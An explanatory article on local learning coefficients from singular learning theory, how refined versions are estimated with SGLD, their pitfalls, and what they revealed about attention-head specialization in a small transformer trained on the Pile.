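# Refined learning coefficients and susceptibilities as evidence of what a model's components learned

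## What is a learning coefficient, and how is it estimated for a trained network?

Researchers use refined local learning coefficients and susceptibilities to work out which patterns in the training data shaped which parts of a trained neural network. A typical question is whether one small group of weights in a language model was shaped mainly by computer code. Both measurements come from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe has developed since about 2001, and both are based on a number called the local learning coefficient (LLC). Roughly, the LLC measures how fast the set of nearby weight settings that perform almost as well shrinks as the allowed drop in performance gets smaller. A low value means the weights have plenty of room to change without hurting performance.

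Most of the work that applies these ideas to neural networks comes from Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, and its collaborators at the University of Melbourne. Timaeus studies how training data determine the shape of the loss, how that shape affects training, and which algorithms the trained network ends up running. These researchers also built the estimators and ran most of the experiments with them, so tests by outside groups are especially valuable. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran one such test at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*.

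### Weights, loss and attention heads

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A language model is a network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. Its loss on a body of text is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The final weights are a single point, usually written w*, in a space with one dimension per weight.

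Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer reads these lists, computes something from them and adds the result back. An attention head is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. At each position, it scores the current and earlier tokens and adds a mixture of information from them, weighted by the scores, to that position's list. Some heads have simple behavior, such as always attending to the previous token. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. The other main part of a layer, the MLP, processes each position separately. Pythia-1B, the openly released model that Ji and colleagues studied, has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 parts. Below, a component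 means any chosen subset of the weights, such as those of one head, that is studied while all the other weights are held fixed.

A test score doesn't show how a model produced its answers. Levine (2026) warns in *Math for AI safety*, an invitation to mathematicians, that two networks can fit the same data by different internal mechanisms and be indistinguishable on held-out examples from the same source, yet may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Someone who knew which component carries which skill, and which data put it there, could look for the difference directly. The standard tool for this is ablation, which removes a component's output, or replaces it with its average over many inputs, and measures how much the predictions change. Ablation is direct, but its result depends on the replacement, and Ji and colleagues point out that if several heads perform the same function, removing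 any one of them may not reveal it. A measurement on the weights needs no replacement value, and researchers can repeat it for every component at every stage of training.

Showing that a head has not learned to match brackets is harder than showing that it has. To show that it has, it is enough that the measurement gives a strong signal on text full of brackets and that ablating the head badly damages the model's bracket matching. A weak signal, however, is expected both when the structure is missing and when the measurement cannot detect it. How well a weak signal supports absence therefore depends on the measurement's sensitivity, the probability that it flags a structure that is present. A weak signal is some evidence of absence if the measurement flags nine in ten such structures, but almost none if it flags one in ten. Someone who had to certify that a model never picked up a particular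 dangerous skill would need to show absence.

### Counting the good settings nearby

The LLC exists because many settings of the weights can compute the same function. If two weights u and v enter a model only through their sum, raising u by 0.3 and lowering v by 0.3 doesn't change what the model does. Real networks have many similar but more complicated redundancies. Levine notes that if one column of a weight matrix is zero, the matching row of the matrix before it can take any values without affecting the output. In networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out also leaves the output unchanged. Statisticians call such models singular, and classical formulas that apply a fixed penalty for every parameter are inaccurate for them.

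The remedy is to measure the volume of settings near w* that have nearly the same loss as w*. Let K be the excess loss, which is the loss at a setting minus the loss at w*, and let V(t) be the volume of nearby settings with K below a tolerance t. The measurement is the fraction of this volume that remains when the tolerance is halved, V(t/2)/V(t).

Take one weight x, with K = x². At a tolerance of 0.01 the good settings run from −0.1 to 0.1, an interval of width 0.2. At 0.005 the width is 0.141. Halving the tolerance has multiplied the width by 0.707, which is one half to the power 1/2, and that power is the coefficient. The same sum for other losses, with every weight confined to the range from −1 to 1, gives:

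| Excess loss K | Volume at t = 0.01 | Volume at t = 0.005 | Fraction left | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.200 | 0.141 | 0.707 | 1/2 |
| x⁴ | 0.632 | 0.532 | 0.841 | 1/4 |
| (u + v)² | 0.390 | 0.278 | 0.712, tending to 0.707 | 1/2 |
| 0 (x has no effect) | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

The third row has two weights, but the good settings form a strip along the line u = −v, and only the width of the strip shrinks. The weights are therefore under just one constraint, which gives a learning coefficient of 1/2.

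Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned this into a definition for trained networks, by applying a theorem of Watanabe's to a small ball around w*. As t goes to zero,

V(t) ≈ c · t^λ · (log 1/t)^(m−1),

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a whole number, the multiplicity, which is 1 in all the examples above. When m is 1, λ has a reading in terms of information: it is the number of extra bits one needs to describe the good region each time one halves an already small tolerance. If every one of d weights behaves like x², the coefficient is d/2. A direction along which the loss rises only as the fourth power adds 1/4, and a free direction adds nothing. The multiplicity matters in cases such as K = a²b², where the good settings hug both axes and form a cross. Levine works this one out: the coefficient is 1/2 and m is 2, so the area shrinks like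 √t times a logarithm.

A solution with more structure usually constrains more parameters, which raises its LLC. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives theoretical coefficients for a toy model of superposition, a tiny network that has six features but only two dimensions to represent them in. A solution that represents five of the features, as the corners of a pentagon, has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.0687. Representing the sixth feature as well lowers the loss to 0.0482 but fixes three more parameters, which raises the LLC by 3/2 to 8.5.

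The learning coefficient uses the exponent rather than the volume itself because the volume depends on the units of the weights. Replacing x² with 4x² changes the two widths in the table to 0.1 and 0.0707, but the fraction left is still 0.707. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that any smooth, invertible change of the weights' coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged. The exact coefficient therefore does not distinguish a steep valley from a shallow one, since 100x² and x² both have a coefficient of 1/2. It does depend on the data, because the data determine the loss and therefore which changes to the weights count as harmless.

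### What the number means in Bayesian statistics

In Watanabe's theory the coefficient is more than a description of shape. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one setting of the weights. It keeps a probability distribution over all of them, the posterior, and updates it as data come in. For n examples, the share of the posterior that falls in the neighbourhood of a solution w* depends on a quantity called the free energy, which to leading order is

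n · L(w*) + λ · log n,

with L the loss per example. The lower the free energy, the larger the share. So the learner trades accuracy against complexity, and λ is the price of complexity. Suppose solution A has an LLC of 10, and solution B has an LLC of 20 but a loss lower by 0.01 per example. B's advantage in fit is 0.01n and its handicap is 10 log n. With a thousand examples A wins easily; the two draw level at about 9,100 examples, and beyond that B takes over. *Patterning* (2026) calls the resulting preference for low-λ solutions, among those with equal loss, internal model selection. The coefficient also governs generalization: when the model can represent the truth exactly, the expected error of the Bayesian prediction on new data from the same source is about λ/n.

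The theorems are about Bayesian learning, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which follows noisy estimates of the downhill direction computed from small batches of data. Levine describes it as a central open question whether the same geometry predicts where stochastic gradient descent ends up. Lau and colleagues found suggestive evidence that it does, though this is a correlation in one family of models. They trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. In runs whose training loss had mostly reached zero, the settings that gave better test accuracy also gave lower estimated LLCs.

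The LLC also measures complexity only relative to a given model. It reflects how much information it takes to specify a solution within that model, which need not match anyone's idea of a simple rule. Lau and colleagues give a contrived example with one weight w between 0 and 1, where the model outputs w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The simple function sits at w = 1, where the loss rises quadratically, and has a coefficient of 1/2. The lookup table sits at w = 0, where the loss is extremely flat, and has a coefficient of 1/16, so it counts as simpler by this measure. They suspect that real networks are better behaved, but leave this as a direction for research.

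### From the definition to an estimate

Nobody can compute the volume of a region in a space of a billion dimensions at a vanishing tolerance. Lau and colleagues replaced the volume with an average that a computer can sample. They set up a probability distribution over weight settings, the localized posterior, whose density at w is proportional to

exp( −nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖² ).

The first term favours settings with low loss. The second favours settings close to the trained weights. The estimate of the LLC is then

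nβ × ( average of L(w) over the localized posterior − L(w*) ).

The learning coefficient is estimated by randomly perturbing the trained weights in a way that favors low loss, then multiplying the average rise in loss by nβ. If the loss barely rises, the estimate is small.

Leaving the γ term aside, a short argument shows why this estimate recovers the volume exponent λ. If the volume of settings with excess loss below t grows like t^λ, then the density of volume at excess loss t is proportional to t^(λ−1). The posterior weights this density by e^(−nβt), which makes the average of t equal to λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives λ. For example, with nβ = 1,000 and K = x², the average excess loss is 0.0005 and the estimate is 0.5. With K = x⁴, the average is 0.00025 and the estimate is 0.25.

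The setting nβ is the inverse temperature, where n is the number of data points and β weakens or strengthens their influence. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. The draws have a typical excess loss of λ/(nβ), so nβ in effect sets the tolerance of the measurement, and a larger nβ keeps the draws closer to the bottom of the valley. Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n, the value at which a theorem by Watanabe connects the average loss to the free energy. For a million data points, that makes nβ about 72,000.

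The localization strength γ stops the draws from drifting away. Along a free direction the loss exerts no pull at all, so without γ a sampler could wander into some other valley. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) states the aim as a region large enough to take in the minimum under study and small enough to leave out its neighbours. But γ also biases the answer. Ji and colleagues write out the estimate for a loss that is exactly quadratic, and in the notation used here each direction of curvature μ contributes

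½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ).

With nβμ = 100, the direction contributes 0.495 when γ = 1, close to the true 1/2. It contributes 0.25 when γ = 100 and only 0.05 when γ = 900, although it is equally constrained in all three cases. Two estimates are therefore comparable only if their settings match. Unlike the exact coefficient, an estimate also depends on how steep the valley is. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that for suitable γ the localized version has the same coefficient as the original definition.

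The remaining step is to sample from the localized posterior, usually with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary training with noise added.

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Pick a small batch of data, and compute and record the loss on it at the current weights.
3. Move the weights a small step downhill on that loss, with the slope multiplied by nβ, and at the same time pull them back towards w* with a force proportional to γ and to the distance they have strayed.
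4. Add a little random noise to every weight, with a variance equal to the step size.
5. Repeat from step 2 many times, throw away the early losses, average the rest, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

The noise spreads the weights out and the two pulls draw them back, and this balance makes the visited settings approximately follow the localized posterior when the steps are small. The step size needs the most care. If it is too small, the weights have not spread out fully by the end of the run and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the run becomes unstable and the estimate is too high, or the numbers diverge. Lau and colleagues advise running until the recorded loss is fully flat. In their tests on known cases, they ran between 10,000 and 50,000 steps and kept the last tenth. For large models, Timaeus reports that a few hundred draws over a handful of runs often give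 consistent values. This consistency suggests that the noise is small, but it would not reveal a bias common to all the runs.

The derivation also assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is rarely at one. The sampler can then find points with lower loss than w* and return a negative estimate, which makes no sense for a volume exponent. A stronger γ or a shorter run can hide this problem, but the sampler then explores less of the region around w*. Partly for such reasons, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the local volume itself from a small number of samples. It measures closeness by the change in the network's predictions, so the method also applies far from any minimum.

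Lau and colleagues could check their estimator in one realistic family, deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights, where a formula gives the true coefficient. Their estimates agreed well with it. No such formula exists for transformers, so researchers mostly compare estimates, either between two stages of training or between two heads of the same model. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) compare heads in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. To estimate each head's coefficient, they let SGLD move only that head's weights.

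## How can a learning coefficient be restricted to one component or one kind of data?

The LLC of a whole network is a single number. If it rises during training, the weights have less room to move, but a researcher can't tell from it which head changed or which kind of text caused the change. The definition lets a researcher choose which weights may vary and which data go into the loss. Wang and colleagues restrict the weights to get the weight-refined LLC and the data to get the data-refined LLC. Restricting both gives, for example, a coefficient for one attention head on computer code.

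### Holding the rest of the network still

Divide the weights into v, the weights of the chosen component, and u, all the others, so that the trained network sits at w* = (u*, v*). Choose a data distribution q′ and write L′ for the loss on it. Now fix u at u*, and let vol(t) be the volume of settings v near v* whose loss L′(u*, v) lies within t of the trained loss L′(u*, v*). The refined coefficient is

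λ(v, q′) = − lim log₂ [ vol(t/2) / vol(t) ] as t goes to zero.

This is the same halving test as for the ordinary LLC. The result is the weight-refined LLC when q′ is the training distribution, and the data-refined LLC when v contains every weight in the network.

A toy model shows how the two refinements work together. It has three weights: x matters only for prose, y only for code, and z for both. The excess loss is x² + z² on prose and y² + z² on code. The training data are half prose and half code, so the training loss is ½x² + ½y² + z². The exact coefficients are:

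| Weights that may vary | Training mixture | Prose | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y and z | 3/2 | 1 | 1 |
| x | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| y | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| z | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

On the training mixture, the weights x, y and z all have a coefficient of 1/2, so weight refinement alone cannot distinguish them. On code, the coefficient of x drops to 0, while those of y and z stay at 1/2.

Here the three single-weight coefficients add up to the coefficient of the whole model because each weight constrains something different, but this isn't true in general. Ji and colleagues point to the loss (u + v)², where each weight has a coefficient of 1/2 and so does the pair, since both weights affect the same output. Freezing other weights can also lower a coefficient. For the loss (y + x²)², the joint coefficient is 1/2, but with y frozen at 0 the loss becomes x⁴ and the coefficient of x is 1/4. A weight-refined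 LLC therefore describes a component with the other weights fixed at their current values, rather than the component's share of a total.

### Sampling one component

The estimator needs two changes. SGLD computes its step as before, and the researcher then discards the part of the step that would move any weight outside the component. The batches come from q′ instead of the training data, both for the slope that steers the sampler and for the losses that go into the average. The reading is

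nβ × ( average of L′(u*, v) over the draws − L′(u*, v*) ).

Wang and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer with about three million weights and no MLPs. They set nβ to 30, γ to 200 and the step size to 0.001, ran four chains of 200 draws each, and kept every draw. This nβ is far from the value given by the rule β = 1/log n. Researchers depart from that rule mainly because the sampler works better at other temperatures. An estimate of 3 at nβ = 30 means the loss rose by 0.1 per token on average.

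With a γ of 200, even a weight that has no effect on the loss typically moves only about 0.07 from its trained value. The pull is strong enough that the starting point stops affecting a chain within about twenty steps, so keeping the early draws lowers a shallow direction's contribution by only about 3%, according to a formula that Ji and colleagues give for quadratic losses. The bias that γ itself introduces is more serious. A direction of curvature 1 contributes ½ × 30/230, or 0.065, to the estimate, but 0.5 to the exact coefficient.

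This matters most for rare data. Suppose code makes up only 1% of the toy model's training mixture. The loss in y is then 0.01y², which is still quadratic, so the exact coefficient of y on the mixture is still 1/2. But at Wang and colleagues' settings, the reading for y would be 0.0015 on the mixture and 0.115 on code alone, 77 times as much. Changing the data can therefore magnify a direction that has little effect on the reading for the training mixture. The reading also depends on how the researcher averages the loss. In one bracket-matching loss that Ji and colleagues use, positions without a closing bracket contribute zero but still count in the average, so the frequency of closing brackets alone changes the scale of the loss and therefore the reading.

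### What the readings are meant to show

Wang and colleagues treat the weight-refined LLC as the amount of information a component holds about all the patterns in the training data, and the doubly refined LLC as the amount it holds about the patterns that occur in q′. Both interpretations depend on reading the coefficient as a number of bits.

The paper derives two predictions from this. The first concerns heads that mainly memorize common token sequences, which the paper calls multigrams. If a head's multigrams are uncommon in code, its coefficient should be lower on code than on the training data. The second is that an induction head should have a higher coefficient on code, because code often repeats names and syntax. Both predictions held in a small transformer.

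The second prediction is odd as a claim about exact coefficients. Suppose code makes up a share p of the training text and the trained weights are a minimum for code and for the remaining text separately. Any setting that raises the training loss by less than t then raises the loss on code by less than t/p. So the set of good settings for code is at least as large as the set for the mixture, and the exact coefficient on code cannot be higher. A *reading* can be higher because it also depends on steepness, and the loss on code may rise much faster when one disturbs an induction head. A higher reading on code is still good evidence that the head matters for code, but it measures sensitivity at one temperature and can only loosely be described in bits. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe the LLC more modestly as a kind of ablation that measures how much the loss changes, on average,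 under typical disturbances of the weights.

A refined LLC can be restricted to patterns that a simpler model can predict, rather than to a kind of text. Wang and colleagues did this for a two-layer transformer by training a one-layer transformer and using its predictions as the target. The loss was the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same. The two-layer model's refined LLC on this loss is meant to show how much its heads have learned about these patterns.

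### When the trained weights are not at a minimum

The definition requires v* to be a local minimum of L′, meaning that no nearby setting of the component gives a lower loss on the chosen data. If v* lies on a slope instead, the settings whose loss is within t of the trained loss form a slab whose thickness shrinks in proportion to t. The formula then gives a useless coefficient of 1 for any component, regardless of its size or function.

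Weight refinement makes this condition easier to meet, since v* only has to be a minimum over the component's own weights, but data refinement makes it harder. Training lowers the average loss over the whole mixture, and at a minimum of that average, the slopes on different kinds of data cancel, but each need not be zero. A slope on 90% of the data can balance an opposite slope nine times as steep on the other 10%, so the rarest data can be furthest from their own minimum.

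Ji and colleagues work out what the estimator then returns for a single weight x with loss ½(x − b)². The sampler is centred on x = 0, but the minimum is at b. The reading is

nβ / (2(nβ + γ)) − (nβ)² · b² · (nβ + 2γ) / (2(nβ + γ)²).

The first term is the usual contribution of a direction with curvature 1. The second is a penalty that grows with the square of the displacement b. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, this gives:

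| Displacement b | Reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 1 | −2.6 |

The curvature is 1 in every row, and the exact coefficient at the true minimum is always 1/2. For b = 1, the loss at the starting point is 0.5. The draws centre on x = 0.09, slightly closer to the minimum, and their average loss is 0.415. Multiplying the change of −0.085 by 30 gives −2.6.

Ordinary training can produce such a displacement. Suppose prose makes up 90% of the data, with loss ½(x + 1/9)², and code makes up 10%, with loss ½(x − 1)². The weighted average of the two is ½x² plus a constant, so training ends at x = 0. The reading there is 0.045 on the training mixture, 0.013 on prose and −2.6 on code. The three losses have the same curvature, and moving the weight could reduce the loss most on code, but someone comparing the readings would probably conclude that this weight has least to do with code.

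A real component has thousands of weights, and for a quadratic loss the contributions of separate directions add up. One direction displaced by 1 cancels the contributions of about 56 properly centred directions of the same curvature. A negative total is at least recognisable as an error, but a total of 0.3 that should have been 3 is easy to mistake for evidence that the component has learned little about the probe data.

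Increasing γ does not correct for a displaced minimum. With γ = 3,000, the estimate at b = 1 moves from −2.6 to −0.29, and at nβ = 30 no value of γ makes it positive once b exceeds 0.18. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* describes a different precaution, for runs in which the sampler escapes to a better solution. The researchers ran ten chains and discarded any in which more than 5% of the draws had a lower loss than the starting point. This removes the worst cases, but it also selects the chains that failed to find the better solution, and it requires a starting point that most chains do not escape.

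Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the loss. They measure the KL divergence from the trained model's predictions to those of the disturbed model. This is zero at the trained weights and never negative, so the trained weights are an exact minimum on any inputs. If the squared losses in the prose-and-code example come from a model that predicts the number x with fixed noise, this change gives a reading of 0.045 on all three datasets. The cross-entropy reading measures how tightly the data hold the component in place, whereas the KL reading measures how tightly the model's current behaviour on those inputs does, including its mistakes. The KL reading may well be better for finding which components are active on code, but it is not quite right for finding what a component has learned correctly about code.

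The condition may also matter less than it seems. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, break the distribution of token sequences into patterns of decreasing strength, called modes. They prove, under assumptions about how the model's gradients respond to weak patterns, that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold. The estimate then describes an "effective" distribution without the weak modes. A network in the middle of training may be close to a minimum for this simplified distribution even though it still has many rare patterns to learn, which would explain why estimates during training often look sensible. The inverse temperature determines how weak a pattern can be and still affect the estimate.

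This helps with the training distribution, where the network has usually learned the strong patterns first. It helps much less with a probe distribution whose strong patterns the network fits badly, such as the one-layer model's predictions, which the two-layer model was not trained to match. As the two-layer model learns more, its predictions should move away from the one-layer model's, and this alone can lower the estimated coefficient. Wang and colleagues interpret a relative fall in these estimates as heads losing information about simple multigrams. They support this interpretation with ablations, and it may be right, but the fall alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

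### Trusting the order but not the values

Wang and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that the estimator presumes a local minimum, that they have no clear way to check for one, and that the condition probably fails at the training checkpoints where they use the estimator. They also cannot guarantee that the estimated values are accurate. They claim only to have reason to believe, without proof, that if one head has a higher weight-refined estimate than another, its true coefficient is also higher. Lau and colleagues are similarly cautious, and advise comparing estimates only between models that share a context and differ in one factor.

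*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) supports the caution about values by comparing SGLD estimates with exact coefficients for small networks with polynomial activations. SGLD was too low in every configuration where it gave an estimate. For quadratic activations, the error grew from 9.7% at depth one to 75.2% at depth five. The exact coefficients also fall with depth in these networks, so errors of this kind would make the decline look steeper without changing the order.

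In general, though, the estimates may not rank two heads in the same order as their true coefficients. For example, consider two heads whose losses are exactly quadratic and properly centred, again with nβ = 30 and γ = 300. The data constrain ten directions of head A, each with curvature 1, and four directions of head B, each with curvature 100. The true coefficients are 5 for A and 2 for B, but the estimates are 0.45 for A and 1.8 for B. Two heads in the same model have the same number of weights, and a researcher can use the same settings for both, but their losses can still differ in steepness. Finding out whether real heads differ enough for this to matter takes evidence from outside the estimator, such as ablations.

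Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently by their final readings alone and needed each head's whole curve over training. Each curve compares a head with itself at fixed settings, so a constant difference in steepness between two heads is not a problem, although steepness can also change during training. The settings still affect the curves. When Wang and colleagues raised nβ from 23 to 30, some boundaries between developmental stages shifted slightly on several datasets, and they thought the new settings were a more likely cause than the data.

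## What did refined learning coefficients show about attention heads?

In a paper published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wang and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads in each layer, small enough for people to check by hand. It trained for about 50,000 steps on a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of varied text that includes computer code. Earlier researchers had analyzed the inner workings of models of this design, so there was some idea of which heads to expect. Wang and colleagues estimated a coefficient for each of the 16 heads at checkpoints throughout training, on the Pile, on code from GitHub, and against the predictions of a one-layer transformer.

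### Five stages of training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already divided this training run into stages in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They estimated the LLC of the whole network at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve and put a boundary wherever it levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the model that matched the boundaries.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
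|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model predicts from the current token alone (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It starts to use token positions and learns common longer sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

Each entry had its own measurement. At the end of LM1, for instance, the model's predictions were closer to the bigram frequencies of the text than at any other time. In LM2, zeroing the part of the model that encodes position began to increase the loss.

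LM3 and LM4 belong together because induction takes two heads. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread describes the mechanism. Suppose a text contains "Marlow Finch" and, much later, "Marlow" again. In the first layer, a previous-token head has added to the position of "Finch" the information that "Marlow" came just before it. In the second layer, an induction head at the second "Marlow" uses that information to attend to "Finch" and raises the probability that "Finch" comes next. A one-layer model cannot do this, since the second step needs the result of the first. Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads that would later form this circuit began to read from and write to the same part of the residual stream in LM2, before any measurable change in attention patterns or predictions.

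The coefficient fell during LM3, although the model was acquiring new heads. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may explain this, but leave the question open. They don't claim that these stages are universal, and LM3 did not occur in some of the three further runs that Wang and colleagues trained from different random starting points.

### Finding out what each head does

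To check the refined coefficients, Wang and colleagues described the heads by a separate method. They took one head at a time, replaced its output with its average output, and searched 100,000 training samples for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. A program then tried to match each of these tokens to a known pattern, checking in order for induction, an opening symbol and its matching close, common sequences with gaps ("prevent … from"), and common unbroken sequences ("Chamber of Commerce"). The last three all count as multigrams. The researchers also inspected examples by hand.

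Heads are numbered by layer and position, both counted from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head of the second layer.

| Type | Heads | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Attend to the token just before |
| Current-token | 0:5 | Attends almost only to the current token |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text |
| Multigram, matching pairs | 0:7, 1:3, 1:5 | Close brackets and quotation marks, or complete pairs such as "neither … nor" |
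| Multigram, other | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 | Complete memorized sequences |

Some labels are better supported than others. Matching pairs explained 98% of the tokens for head 1:5, but 43% for 1:3 and only 23% for 0:7, where the researchers had to explain the rest by manual inspection. "Multigram" is also the default label for any head that fits none of the other types. The researchers say they do not fully understand what the current-token head is for.

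### Curves that separate the types

The heads' weight-refined curves look alike early in training and then diverge. Heads of the same type tend to have curves of similar shape and height. In the second layer, four different clustering algorithms all separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. When set to find more groups, they put the two bracket-like heads, 1:3 and 1:5, together.

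The groups match the head types less well in the first layer. When set to find two groups, the algorithms put the current-token head and both previous-token heads in one group, along with 0:0, which is a multigram head by its final behaviour. Its history may explain this. At step 8,500 it was spreading its attention over the spaces in the preceding text, and it became an ordinary multigram head only later. Its ablation scores also differed from those of the other multigram heads for much of training. So the curve may have grouped 0:0 correctly by its development, which the multigram label doesn't reflect.

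The match between curves and types is slightly less independent than it sounds. The algorithms received each head's curve on code as well as its curve on the Pile, and Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by eye because the standard statistics for that choice did not work with eight curves per layer. The three extra runs are the strongest evidence against this worry. Groups fitted to the first run mostly assigned the heads of the other runs to the right types, with a few errors. In one run a previous-token head was assigned to the current-token type, and in another the current-token head did not stand out.

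Wang and colleagues also compared the curves with the Hessian trace, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions at the trained weights. When restricted to single heads, the trace separated some of the same types in the first layer. It was ambiguous in the second layer, where the curve of induction head 1:6 could be mistaken for that of a multigram head, and it was noisier throughout. They argue that any agreement is meaningful because the two methods are so different. The Hessian trace uses second derivatives at a single point, while the refined learning coefficient uses slopes at many nearby points.

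That argument is weaker than it looks at the settings they used. For a quadratic loss, a direction of curvature μ adds about 0.075μ to the estimated LLC when μ is well below 6.7. A head with only shallow directions would therefore have an estimated LLC almost proportional to its Hessian trace, whether or not the estimate captured anything the trace misses. The two measures differ in steep directions. A curvature of 50 adds 0.44 to the estimate and a curvature of 5,000 adds 0.50, though the second adds a hundred times as much to the trace. This may be why the trace of the whole model kept rising after LM4 while its LLC mostly stopped rising.

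Ablation scores, tracked over training in the same way, distinguished the previous-token heads, the current-token head and induction head 1:7, but distinguished head 1:6 less clearly. At the end of training, ranking the heads by refined coefficient gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how much the loss rose when the researchers replaced each head's output with its output on an unrelated text.

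Without this extra work, the curves would have given groups of heads with no names attached, because nothing in a curve's height or shape identifies induction. The final values alone would not have given the groups, since induction heads and bracket matchers both tend to end with low values, and the two induction heads end at nearly the same one. Wang and colleagues therefore needed the whole curves, and they say their other results, including the ablations, also relied on comparing different moments in training. The method needs saved checkpoints, so outsiders can't draw the curves if a developer releases only the finished weights.

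### More memorized sequences, higher readings

Among multigram heads, those that had memorized more sequences ended with higher weight-refined coefficients, as one would expect if the coefficient measures information in bits. A head that completes "Associated Press", "years ago" and hundreds of other phrases has to store each one, while an induction head applies one rule to any pair of tokens.

The researchers ablated each head, took the 1,000 most affected tokens, and counted how many different multigrams they contained. The bracket-like heads had the fewest, the heads that specialize in sequences with gaps had somewhat more, and the heads that complete unbroken sequences had the most. This count doesn't use any estimate of a learning coefficient, so it is an independent check.

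The count is coarse, though, because it measures the variety among a fixed number of tokens, so a head that closes parentheses thousands of times scores 1 for all of them. The correlation also covers at most eleven heads. Steepness could produce the same ordering if disturbing a head that predicts many different phrases raises the loss on more tokens. The readings would then still be useful for ranking heads by how much they store, but the ranking would not confirm the interpretation in bits. The readings alone would have ordered the multigram heads by complexity without showing what that complexity consists of.

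### Two induction heads on code

Induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 look like duplicates on the training data, since both complete repeated sequences and their weight-refined learning coefficients are almost the same at the end of training. When Wang and colleagues measured the loss on GitHub code instead, both heads had higher coefficients than the multigram heads in their layer, and the coefficient of 1:6 was well above that of 1:7. They predicted that 1:6 had specialized further in the repetitions common in code.

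They tested this by ablating each head and looking at the texts where the loss rose most. For head 1:6, these tended to involve repetitions with punctuation and special characters. For head 1:7, the examples were less syntactic. This difference is only a tendency judged from examples, but it matches what the readings had suggested. An ordinary count of induction behaviour would have given both heads the same label.

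The code readings also suggested when each head developed, with the curve for 1:6 peaking several thousand steps after the curve for 1:7. To check the timing, the researchers used the in-context learning score, which is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. The score falls as a model gets better at using what it has read so far. With 1:7 ablated, the fall depends mainly on 1:6, and it coincided with the peak in the code reading of 1:6. With 1:6 ablated instead, the fall coincided with the peak for 1:7. This is probably the paper's best result for the data-refined coefficient, because the definitions of the coefficient and the score have so little to do with each other.

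The Hessian trace values on code were too noisy to interpret. The other runs provide little evidence about the split, because two of the four runs produced only one induction head.

The experiment does not settle whether code caused head 1:6 to become different. Wang and colleagues write that code may have influenced the head significantly, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. Both heads had the same training data. A high refined learning coefficient on code means that the head matters for code now, but it could have come to matter by specializing in punctuation found in all kinds of text. A second training run without code would test this, but Wang and colleagues did not do one.

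Code was also the only kind of data that changed the curves much. The researchers computed data-refined coefficients of the whole network on children's stories, Wikipedia text, several human languages, and scientific abstracts from four fields. Most of the curves looked like the Pile curve shifted up or down, with only small changes in the stage boundaries. The coefficient evidently depended little on the topic of the text and more on its patterns, which are different in code.

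### A circuit for nested brackets

The two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model until about LM3, then outperforms it. The fourth finding began with a guess that, if this improvement comes partly from heads in different layers cooperating on harder multigrams, some heads might have to give up the simple multigrams they learned first. To look for this, Wang and colleagues used the refined learning coefficients that take a one-layer transformer's predictions as the target.

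Up to LM3, the heads' readings on this target were similar to their readings on the Pile, and afterwards they fell relative to the Pile readings. They fell most for the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, as expected, because these heads had helped with simple multigrams early on and then taken on other functions. But the readings for the first-layer multigram heads fell just as much. It was odd that these heads would lose information about multigrams, because ablation showed that they were involved in multigram prediction throughout training.

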